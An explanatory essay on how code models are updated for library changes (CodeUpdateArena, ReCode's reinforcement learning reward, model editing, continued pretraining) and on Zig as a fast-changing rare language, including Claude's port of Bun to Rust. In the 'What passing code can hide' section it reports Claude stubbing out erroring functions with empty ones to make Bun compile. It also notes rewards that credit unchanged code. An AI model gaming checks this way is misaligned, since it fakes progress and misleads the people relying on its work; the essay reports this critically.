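A model's pretraining data may already include a real library change, which weakens any test based on that change. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented changes. For example, it gives NumPy's `argsort`, which returns the order that would sort a list, a new parameter `reverse` for sorting from largest to smallest. GPT-4 wrote a description, tests and a working version for each change, and the researchers discarded about half of the changes by hand. The benchmark has 161 changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages, and 670 programming tasks that suit the changed functions.

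A model could solve many of these tasks without the changed function, so an answer counts only if it passes every test with the changed function installed and fails at least one with the original. Without being told of the change, GPT-4 passed the tests 54.1% of the time, but only 2.7% of its answers used the change.

| Model | Not told | Documentation in context | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples |
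|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 34.1% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 58.7% | | |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 6.7B | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

Training on the documentation did not help, because it taught the models to predict the text of the description, not to call the function. Training on solved examples worked much better and needed only two examples of the change, each repeated, plus two examples of another change.

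Training on a single change lowered CodeLlama's score on 82 HumanEval problems from 39.8% to 17.0% and DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's from 67.1% to 37.3%, which are large drops for so little training. DeepSeek-Coder v1's score rose slightly. The best result in the table still came from Claude with the documentation in its context, an approach that avoids this kind of loss because it doesn't retrain the model.

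### How ReCode works

*ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) always puts a description of the library change in the context and trains the model to act on it, rather than trying to store each change in the weights. Without this training, models often failed to use the description. In one task, the description said that `math.degrees` could now convert gradians, a unit with 400 to the circle. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote its own conversion formula instead and got it wrong by a factor of two. After training, it called the updated function.

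The training data came from the release notes of nine Python libraries. For each change, GPT-4 wrote one piece of code for the old version and one for the new. Five students with a software background checked the pairs and sent mistakes back to GPT-4. In each of the resulting 1,786 examples, the model receives the library's name, the new version number, the description of the change and the old code, and has to write the new code.

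One example concerns `np.cross`, which computes the cross product of two vectors. NumPy deprecated its use with two-dimensional vectors, so the new code adds a zero to each:

```python
# Old code
a = np.array([1, 2])
b = np.array([3, 4])
result = np.cross(a, b)

# New code
a = np.array([1, 2, 0])
b = np.array([3, 4, 0])
result = np.cross(a, b)
```

The old code returns the number −2, but the new code returns the list 0, 0, −2, so a later line that expects a single number could fail. The students missed this difference, and training did not expose it because the training process never runs the code.

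#### The reward

The reward has two parts. An answer earns 1 point if it puts its reasoning and its code where the instructions ask for them, and loses 1 point if it does not. The code itself then earns

−2 if it is not valid Python, otherwise 3.5 × similarity − 1.5

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how few edits would turn the answer into the reference code. A perfect match therefore earns 2 points for the code and 3 in total.

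Suppose the model copies the old code unchanged in the `np.cross` example. On the lines shown, it misses six of 71 characters. If similarity is the share of characters that need no edit, it is 65/71, or about 0.92, and the total reward is 2.70, which is 90% of the full reward. Such a high reward for changing nothing is a less serious flaw than it seems, because the update rule compares answers with one another.

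#### The update rule

Wu and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt.
2. The program computes the reward r of each answer.
3. It converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.
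4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two answers are perfect and six copy the old code, the advantages are about 1.7 and −0.6, so the small difference in reward becomes a clear signal. But if one of the six contains a syntax error instead, the mean drops, and the remaining five copies of the old code get an advantage of about 0.3. Training would then reinforce them too, though less than the correct answers.

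In the last step, GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range around 1, so the model gains nothing by pushing a token's probability further in one step. A small penalty also keeps the model close to its original state. Wu and colleagues tried a variant called DAPO too, which drops this penalty, allows larger increases and skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

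Rewarding similarity raised the score on CodeUpdateArena by 7.4 points, while rewarding only exact matches, with the same check for valid Python, raised it by 1.1. When none of the eight answers matches exactly, they often all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them.

#### Results

Wu and colleagues tested the models on a corrected version of CodeUpdateArena, with the documentation in the context, and on HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reference code directly.

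| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| | Supervised | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| | ReCode, GRPO | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| | ReCode, DAPO | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | None | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| | Supervised | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| | ReCode, GRPO | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| | ReCode, DAPO | 63.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 75.7% | |
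| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 78.2% | |

ReCode lowered the models' general programming scores by 2–4 points, much less than supervised training did. The 70.2% figure for supervised training may be a misprint, since the paper gives the drop as 11.7 points, but the loss is large either way. After ReCode training, the 7B model did about as well as a reasoning model with more than four times as many parameters. It led by half a point, which is too small to mean much, and the larger model led 86.1% to 84.3% when each had five attempts per task. On 20 tasks that each involved several changes, ReCode raised the 7B model's score from 35% to 60%, while the larger model scored 65%.

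These scores count every program that passes the tests, even if it avoids the changed function. They therefore cannot be compared with Liu and colleagues' stricter scores, and some of the gain may have little to do with library changes. A general improvement in programming is unlikely to explain the gain, though, because HumanEval+ scores fell.

#### The update must still be supplied

ReCode trains a model to use release notes, and that skill carries over to later releases. The training contains no information about those releases, so someone still has to give the model the notes, or an agent has to find them.

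Experiments support this division of labour. *NovelAPIBench* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks with some new functions and tested it on tasks with different ones. When the context included the relevant information, supervised training raised the pass rate from 71.3% to 82.8%, and a variant designed for working with retrieved documents raised it to 85.3%. Without that information, neither got above 2.3%, as expected, since the model had never seen anything about those functions. One round of training can therefore stay useful as libraries change, provided the model is given the relevant documentation each time.

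Supervised training did much better here than in the ReCode experiments, probably because the training tasks resembled the test tasks. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, trained on migrating old code and tested on writing new programs.

Keeping the description of a library change in the context should also help projects that have not upgraded, because a programmer can leave the description out. But every ReCode example updates code from an old version of a library to a new one, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could still write the old calls on request.

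### Editing the weights directly

Model editing is meant to change one piece of a model's knowledge without changing the rest. Researchers developed it for facts such as who holds an office. It needs little new text, sometimes only one piece of code and the call that should follow it.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editing methods on real deprecated functions in Python libraries. They checked whether the edited model wrote the new name in the code used for the edit, in a reworded copy and in different code that called for the same function. They also checked whether its completions of unrelated code stayed the same. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B:

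| Method | Same code | Reworded code | Different code | Unrelated calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Automatic replacement | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

MEMIT, which rewrites the weights thought to store a fact, barely worked. GRACE keeps each edit in a separate memory and is meant to apply it to similar inputs, but in practice it only applied edits to almost identical ones. AdaLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, generalised best of the existing methods but changed about half of the model's unrelated calls. Lin and colleagues designed AdaLoRA-L, which limits the training to layers that matter mainly for the function in question and changes far fewer unrelated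 calls.

The last row shows the name-swapping repair from Wang and colleagues' study of deprecated calls, which is not an edit. On different code it clearly beat every edit. Lin and colleagues object that it slows down completion and often gets the parameters wrong. On the code used for the edit, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole correct line 63.9% of the time, against 22.8% for the name-swapping repair. AdaLoRA-L lost this advantage on different code, which matters most in practice, scoring 21.4% against 22.8%.

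#### Edits that only seem to work

Lin and colleagues compared the text of programs without running them. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) ran the programs that edited models wrote, using invented changes to Python functions. One change made `max` return both the largest number and its position. Edited models often passed the tests by avoiding the changed function. For instance, CodeLlama edited with GRACE solved 41% of one group of tasks within five attempts but used the changed function correctly in only 13%. On tasks that required the changed function, no method scored above 20%, although the published rates suggest there were only ten such tasks.

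Results were worse when edits were applied one after another. Four of the seven methods, including MEMIT, ended up scoring zero on all three models, even on tasks with unchanged functions. One edited model wrote "def" over and over. GRACE did best, scoring 52–58% on tasks with changed functions and 81–95% on the others. Redefining a function as common as `max` is a harsh test, because the model has seen the old behaviour so often. A function in a young library should be easier to edit. But an ordinary release contains many changes, so a method that fails after many edits is of little use for updating a model to match a new release.

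Results from 2026 are not much more encouraging. None of the three editing methods in *NovelAPIBench* significantly improved the model's use of supplied documentation for new functions. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) introduces a newer method, CoRSA, and applies it to CodeUpdateArena. The paper describes methods such as MEMIT as fundamentally unsuited to code because code does not break down into single facts that an edit can replace. MEMIT's scores in the other two studies support this view.

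Editing is also the riskiest option for older projects. A successful edit makes the model write `torch.linalg.svd` instead of `torch.svd`, regardless of the installed version. None of these benchmarks tests edited models on the old call, so nobody knows how often they could still produce it. Editing therefore suits a team whose projects all use the same version.

### Continued pretraining on newer text

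A developer can also resume pretraining on text from after the knowledge cutoff, which can teach many changes at once without anyone having to list them first. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried this with ordinary web text on six models of 1–8 billion parameters. Six billion well-chosen tokens worked about as well as 40 billion from a broader selection. Five of the six models got better at answering questions about news from after their cutoff, including news from after the new training data ended. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by at most one percentage point.

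The averages hide a good deal of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B newly answered 26.0% correctly after the extra training, but got 9.3% wrong that it had answered correctly before. A code model could similarly forget the parameter list of a function that never changed.

Öncel and colleagues attribute the good overall retention to repetition. About 60–70% of the addresses in each new crawl had appeared in earlier ones, so the models were trained on old material again along with the new. The old projects in a new crawl of public code should likewise preserve a model's knowledge of old library versions, though they also reinforce outdated calls.

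#### Old text helps NumPy and hurts PyTorch

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, came closer to the problem of library versions. They updated models month by month with web crawls from 2013 to 2024, then measured how well the models predicted the documentation of successive NumPy and PyTorch releases. The table shows the loss of 3-billion-parameter models relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months at once. Lower is better, and "current" means documentation from about the same time as the latest training data.

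| Training | NumPy, current | NumPy, older | PyTorch, current | PyTorch, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.070 | 0.054 | −0.002 | −0.020 |
| Half new, half old text | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Retrained about every two years | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.057 | 0.035 |

Mixing in old text helped with NumPy, which appears often in early crawls, but hurt with PyTorch, which did not exist until 2016, so no single mixture suits every library. Training on newer text also did not erase the model's knowledge of older PyTorch versions, which helps projects that still use them. But the experiment measured only how well a model predicts documentation, and CodeUpdateArena showed that this can be a poor measure of whether it can use a function.

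#### Training on recent repositories

Changes to code may be better training data than finished files. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes training a model on proposed changes from public projects, each rewritten as a passage to find and its replacement. The model's HumanEval score rose by 5.7 points to 59.8%. Training on raw records of changes, which include line numbers, seemed to do harm. HumanEval tests general programming, so the result shows that training on repositories need not cause forgetting, but not that the model learned new library versions.

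*Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension* (2026) proposes sorting questions about a repository by version and training a model on one period at a time. Each step trains the model to prefer the current answer to the outdated one, while continuing to train it on answers that are still valid. This makes sense for a team that works only on the latest version of its own code. For NumPy it could be harmful, since an answer that is outdated for version 2.4 is still right for someone using 1.26.

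### The cost of keeping up

In Li and colleagues' data, NumPy had 16 releases between 2017 and 2024, about two a year, and PyTorch had 11 between 2021 and 2024, about three a year. A single release can contain hundreds of changes. Chhetri and colleagues counted 196 changes between versions 23 and 24 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and 834 between two consecutive versions of Android's programming interface.

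Editing is ruled out because edits damage one another, not because they take too much computing time. AdaLoRA took 4.8 seconds per edit on average, on a graphics card that a hobbyist could own, so 834 edits would take little more than an hour.

Continued pretraining takes more computation, but Öncel and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with eight processors, and most of the gains came in the first third of training. Li and colleagues' monthly updates used 440 billion tokens in total, compared with 1.16 trillion for retraining about every two years. Finding training data is harder, because hardly any code uses a new release on the day it comes out. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes PriCoder, a method for private libraries that generates programming exercises and solutions from a library's specifications and then trains a model on them. A developer could do the same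 with the specifications of a new public release.

ReCode trains a model once, on 1,786 examples for 5,000 steps. After that, each library release requires adding a few paragraphs of release notes to the model's context.

#### From knowledge cutoff to release

Large developers already release new models often, which updates the weights without any special method. The delay between a model's cutoff and its release limits how much this helps. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in September 2024 with data from before February, a gap of about seven months. For newer models, the dates of the tests described earlier give an upper limit on the gap. GPT-5.5 has a cutoff in December 2025 and was among the models in LibEvoBench in June 2026, so its gap was at most six months. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a cutoff in August 2025, and Next.js tested it in April 2026, so its gap was at most eight months.

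PyTorch has a new release about every four months, so a six-month gap between training cutoff and release leaves a model one or two PyTorch releases behind on its first day, and people keep using it for months afterwards. Whether that matters depends on how much warning the maintainers give. NumPy 2.4 removed `np.trapz` on 20 December 2025, so GPT-5.5's training data can include at most a few days of code written after the removal. But the replacement, `np.trapezoid`, had by then existed alongside it for 18 months, about three times as long as the gap, so code using it had plenty of time to enter the training data. A changed default usually comes without such an overlap, so a model released soon afterwards can get information about the change only from its context.

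## Zig, a changing language with little public code

Zig is a programming language for the kind of low-level work often done in C. It has not reached version 1.0, and its developers still change both the language and its standard library in every release. They often make these changes without a period in which old and new code both work, whereas NumPy kept `np.trapz` working for 18 months after introducing its replacement. Models also have much less Zig than Python to learn from. In the data that BigCode selected from the first version of The Stack to train its StarCoder model in 2023, Python made up about 8% and Zig less than 0.1%.

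### Three releases in 14 months

| Version | Months of work | Contributors | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (August 2025) | 5 | 162 | 647 |
| 0.16 | 8 | 244 | 1,183 |
| 0.17 (October 2026) | 5 | 206 | 925 |

For version 0.15, Zig's release notes warned of "tidal waves of breaking API changes". Version 0.16 then changed how programs read files, use the network, get random numbers and tell the time. All of these operations now go through a value called `io`, which lets the same code run under different systems for handling several tasks at once. Zig's notes for that release give closing a file as a typical upgrade:

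```zig
// Zig 0.15
file.close();

// Zig 0.16
file.close(io);
```

The edit is trivial if the function already has an `io` value. Otherwise, the programmer usually has to pass one down from the start of the program through every function in between.

Version 0.17 removed more syntax, including `a ** b` for repeating an array, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск языка программирования Zig 0.17.0* (2026). Three weeks later, the main development branch changed again. Zig's *Devlog* (2026) describes a new rule that programmers must add parentheses where the order of operations is easy to misread. In this example, `orelse` supplies a fallback for a missing value:

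```zig
// Zig 0.17
const a = x orelse y == z;

// Main branch since October 2026
const a = (x orelse y) == z;
```

The rule required changes to 353 of the more than one million lines of Zig's own code. A model that writes the old form gets an error message that marks the ambiguous operators and shows how version 0.17 interpreted them. An automatic tool can add the parentheses, but the devlog recommends adding them by hand, because the programmer may have meant `x orelse (y == z)`.

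Some changes produce no error. Zig's *0.17.0 Release Notes* list a change to `@hasDecl`, which checks whether a type contains a given name and now returns true only for public names. Code that uses it to look for a private name can still compile, but it will behave as if the name did not exist.

Written explanations are also scarce. In *I'm too dumb for Zig's new IO interface* (2025), the maintainer of several Zig libraries describes trying to upgrade one that sends email and being unable to work out how to use the new version of an encryption function. The maintainer also remarks that Zig has never been known for its documentation. If an experienced user can't learn a function from its official description, adding that description to a model's context probably won't be enough either.

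### A ban on AI contributions and a new host

Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans all text and code from language models on the project's code host and chat channels. It also bans using a model to find bugs, correct spelling, translate a comment or brainstorm ideas that a person then writes up. This goes further than the version Willison (2026) quoted in April, which concerned contributions and comments on the bug tracker. People remain free to write Zig with AI elsewhere.

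The ban does not stop anyone from training on Zig's code, which has an MIT licence. It may make the code more useful for training, for the same reason as Codeberg's rule against AI-written projects. However, the project loses any good work that people do with AI. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser and was then one of the best-known programs written in Zig, had its own copy of the Zig compiler. Willison reported that Bun's developers made this copy compile Bun four times as fast but, because of the ban, did not plan to offer the improvement to Zig. A Zig developer replied with reasons for not accepting the change, so the ban may not have been the only obstacle.

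Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg on 26 November 2025, eight months before Codeberg's votes on AI. Zig's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) mainly blames faults in GitHub Actions, the service that ran the project's automated tests. The service had started choosing jobs seemingly at random, and so many were waiting that even changes to the main branch went unchecked. The announcement does not mention crawlers, but it lists fewer violations of Zig's AI policy as a bonus of the move, since GitHub was promoting a feature that files issues with Copilot.

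The move makes it easier to collect an outdated version of Zig. The project left its GitHub repository online but made it read-only, so a crawl of GitHub now collects a standard library that predates version 0.16. The Stack's third version contains even older code, because its crawl ended shortly before the release of version 0.15. Its rule for choosing between near-identical files could also favour Zig's old repository over a newer copy elsewhere, because the old one has had years to gain stars.

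Anyone can clone the current code from Codeberg, but the project's discussions are now split between Codeberg and GitHub. Zig left its open issues on GitHub and started numbering new ones on Codeberg at 30,000. A developer who collects issues only from GitHub will miss most of the discussion of problems with the new `io` interface. That discussion could make up for thin documentation.

### How well models write rare languages

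The best recent measurements come from other rare languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares common languages such as Python and Java, "low-resource" languages such as Lua, R and Racket, and "no-resource" languages, which models did not learn in pretraining. These are the ranges of first-attempt success for four models on McEval-Hard, the most difficult benchmark in the study:

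| Languages | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| High-resource | about 59–89% |
| Low-resource | 27–84% |
| No-resource | 0–1% |

The score ranges for common and less common languages overlap, so a good model can do better in a less common language than a weaker model does in Python. The large drop in scores comes when a language is missing from the training data.

Zig probably belongs in the middle group, since its code has been public for about ten years. But a feature from its newest release starts out in the same position as a no-resource language, even though the model knows the rest of the syntax. *CangjieBench* (2026) points out that older languages such as Lua and R are flawed examples of scarcity, because models may have seen a lot of code in them, including solutions to the test problems. It instead uses 248 tasks in Cangjie, a general-purpose language released in 2024.

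*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) examined how GPT-5.4 failed in languages designed as puzzles or jokes. In the rarest, such as Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program could start. The documentation in the prompt was not enough for the model to follow the syntax. In Brainfuck, which has more public code, most programs ran but gave the wrong answer. These languages are unusually awkward to write, so the scores are a poor guide to Zig. But the pattern of errors suggests that a compiler's error messages help most with the rarest languages, and that tests become more important once a model knows the syntax.

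### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In the largest demonstration of a model's ability to work with Zig, Claude ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, as described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun had suffered from memory leaks and crashes, partly because its programmers had to free memory by hand in Zig while JavaScript managed its own memory automatically. Rust can free memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs.

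Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, so both he and the company had an interest in showing that the port worked. Claude had a good deal of guidance:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide and also worked out when the program should free each piece of memory.
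2. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude translated all 1,448 Zig files. One copy wrote each translation and two others looked for faults in it.
3. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 copies of Claude fixed in parallel.
4. Claude ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until they all passed on six platforms.

The final version changed more than a million lines. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimated that the port would have taken three engineers a year to do by hand.

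#### What the tests contributed

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Few projects have tests this thorough, and without them Sumner would have had no practical way to check a million new lines. The result is therefore weak evidence about porting a program whose correct behaviour nobody has written down.

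Even these tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the port introduced, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so a program always evaluates the expression inside it. Claude replaced one such call with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds along with the expression inside it. That expression also added a file to a list, so without it the file was never added and pages stopped updating correctly during development.

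Another fault came from a temporary value that Claude never replaced. The value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

#### Reading old Zig and writing current Zig

The port is strong evidence that Claude could read Zig well enough to preserve the behaviour of a very large program. Claude had the original code in its context, so it did not have to remember how Bun worked or which functions a particular version of Zig had. It wrote the new code in Rust, which has much more public code and a stricter compiler. It did not need to know that Zig's `file.close()` now needs an `io` value.

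Bun's faster Zig compiler is more direct evidence that models can write Zig. Most of that compiler is written in Zig, and Bun's reference to the ban suggests that AI wrote at least some of the changes. But it is unclear how much of the AI's code people corrected, and Bun was changing its own copy of the compiler rather than a program that uses the newest standard library.

The port also reduces the supply of Zig code. Any new dataset that leaves out project history, as The Stack's third version does, will contain Rust instead of Zig from Bun's repository. That removes half a million lines of professional Zig, although all of them were written before the port and would have taught models some outdated calls.

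### Learning from little human code

Models learn a rare language partly by transfer. Someone who knows C already understands most of what a Zig program has to do, and a model that has learned C and Rust can reuse much of that knowledge. The faults in Bun show the limits of transfer, since similar code can have different effects. Models sometimes write in the wrong language. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found this to be the second most common error when models wrote C programs, after syntax errors.

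#### Translating tested programs

MultiPL-T, a method that Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues introduced in 2023, creates training examples by translating code from a common language:

1. It collects documented Python functions from The Stack.
2. A model writes tests for each function, and the method keeps functions that pass a thorough set of tests.
3. The model translates each function into the rare language several times.
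4. An ordinary program translates the tests, which is easier because they contain only inputs and expected results.
5. The method keeps the translations that pass and trains the model on them.

This translation method produced tens of thousands of tested examples each for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket, and improved models' scores in all five. It requires a model that can already produce a correct translation occasionally. The translations also tend to keep the conventions of the original language. Python frees memory automatically, so a function translated from Python teaches a model little about which part of a Zig program should free which memory.

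Another approach is to turn existing code into exercises. Tu and colleagues produced about 150 billion tokens of training material this way, but covered only 11 of the 80 language categories in their archive. They trained the program that selects suitable files on 50,000 labelled files per language. Only 3.7% of Python files were mainly about algorithms, and at that rate 50,000 files in a rare language would include about 1,850 such files. Methods that select the best code from a large collection therefore favour languages with a lot of public code.

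#### Reinforcement learning with a compiler

*Agnostics* (2025) needs no example programs in the new language. It uses reinforcement learning on problems that specify only what a program should read and print, such as reading the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and printing 6. The output can be checked the same way in any language, so adding one requires only a short file of instructions for compiling and running its programs.

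In tests on Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, the method raised Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to about the level of other open models with 16 to 70 billion. A developer could apply it to Zig by installing version 0.17 and training the model on its own attempts to write code. An attempt that used an outdated call would fail to compile and earn no reward, even if the training corpus contained thousands of examples of that call. Unlike retraining on release notes, this would not require anyone to list the changes first, but the model would still have to find the new form somehow.

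That condition is a serious one. As with ReCode, a model that makes eight attempts at a problem learns nothing if all eight get the same reward. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^8

With a success rate of 27%, the bottom of the range for low-resource languages, the chance is about 92%. With a rate of 1%, the top of the range for no-resource languages, it is about 8%. Reinforcement learning should therefore work much better for low-resource languages than for no-resource ones. Documentation in the context, or some training on translated programs, could raise the success rate for a new language enough for reinforcement learning to work.

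A compiler also helps without any training, by letting a model correct its own code. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, compiler access reduced syntax errors by 75.5% and references to undefined functions by 86.8%. It reduced the number of programs in the wrong language by only 43.6%, perhaps because the error messages for those programs were confusing. The tests used C, a common language, so these figures may not carry over to Zig. But the compiler helped most with references to undefined functions, which a model tends to produce after a library removes something.

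#### What passing code can hide

A program can compile without doing its job. Claude started replacing functions that had errors with empty ones when Sumner asked it to get all parts of Bun to compile. Changing the instructions, including those for the copies of Claude that reviewed the code, solved the problem within hours. The tests matter because reinforcement learning that rewarded only compilation would encourage the same shortcut.

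Tests of a program's output also miss faults such as memory leaks. Before the port, Bun leaked about 3 megabytes each time it bundled a certain project, so 2,000 runs in one process used 6.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 gigabytes in the new version. A test that compared only the results could have passed both versions. Developers can extend the reward to cover such faults by measuring memory use or running a leak detector, but they have to think of each check.

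Design is harder to measure. A Zig function that needs an `io` value can create its own:

```zig
var threaded: Io.Threaded = .init_single_threaded;
const io = threaded.io();
```

Zig's release notes offer this as a workaround but recommend that functions accept `io` as a parameter, so that the main program can choose one system for all of them. Both versions compile and would pass the same simple tests. Training on those results alone would not teach a model to use the recommended design, and the model might use the workaround more often because it requires fewer changes. It could learn the difference from release notes, code reviews or well-written projects, which may be more useful for a young language than a much larger amount of working code.

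### Whether assistants entrench older tools

If models write popular languages better, programmers may choose those languages more often and publish more code in them, widening the gap. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, named after the saying that the rich get richer. They gave models thousands of algorithm problems and hundreds of tasks that involved choosing a framework. The models succeeded more often with popular languages and frameworks.

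Another study from that year, *LLMs Love Python* by Twist, Zhang and colleagues, measured which tools models chose when nobody named one. On benchmark problems that any language could solve, eight models used Python 90–97% of the time. When starting projects for which Python was a poor choice, they still used it in 58% of cases. In 83% of the project tasks, the language they used contradicted their own recommendations. The models also favoured well-established libraries.

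Both studies support the claim that models of the time favoured established tools, but neither measured what programmers went on to use. A model's preference affects adoption only when someone leaves the choice to the model. As an invented example, suppose people choosing for themselves would use a new language in 20% of their projects, and a model would never pick it. The language's share would fall to 18% if people left a tenth of these choices to the model, and to 10% if they left half. An agent working on an existing project normally uses that project's language, so the model's preference matters mostly at the start of new projects, and perhaps most for beginners who have no preference.

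Zig has not obviously suffered. Commits per month rose from about 129 for version 0.15 to 148 for 0.16 and 185 for 0.17, while the project refused all help from AI. Ghostty, a terminal program written in Zig, had 172 contributors to its October 2026 release, according to *Zig*, a collection of news on the Russian site linux.org.ru. JetBrains now uses Ghostty's core library for the terminals in all its programming tools. This evidence shows activity and one product's success, not how many people choose Zig, and Zig might have grown faster without AI assistants. But it does count against the stronger claim that a language can't grow once models favor its rivals.

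AI companies can also spread a young tool directly. Sumner started Bun in 2021, and people now download it more than 22 million times a month. Claude Code runs on it, so many programmers use Bun without having chosen it. A model's preference for older tools doesn't affect that kind of adoption.

The port suggests that code models could either help or hurt young languages. Sumner writes that until recently, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. If models make such a change practical, choosing a young language becomes less risky, because a team that regrets the choice can switch. But a young language's most successful projects can also move to established languages more easily. Sumner chose Rust for its handling of memory, not because Claude preferred it, but Claude's skill at writing Rust made the choice practical. A study that only asked models which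 language they would pick could not detect this influence.
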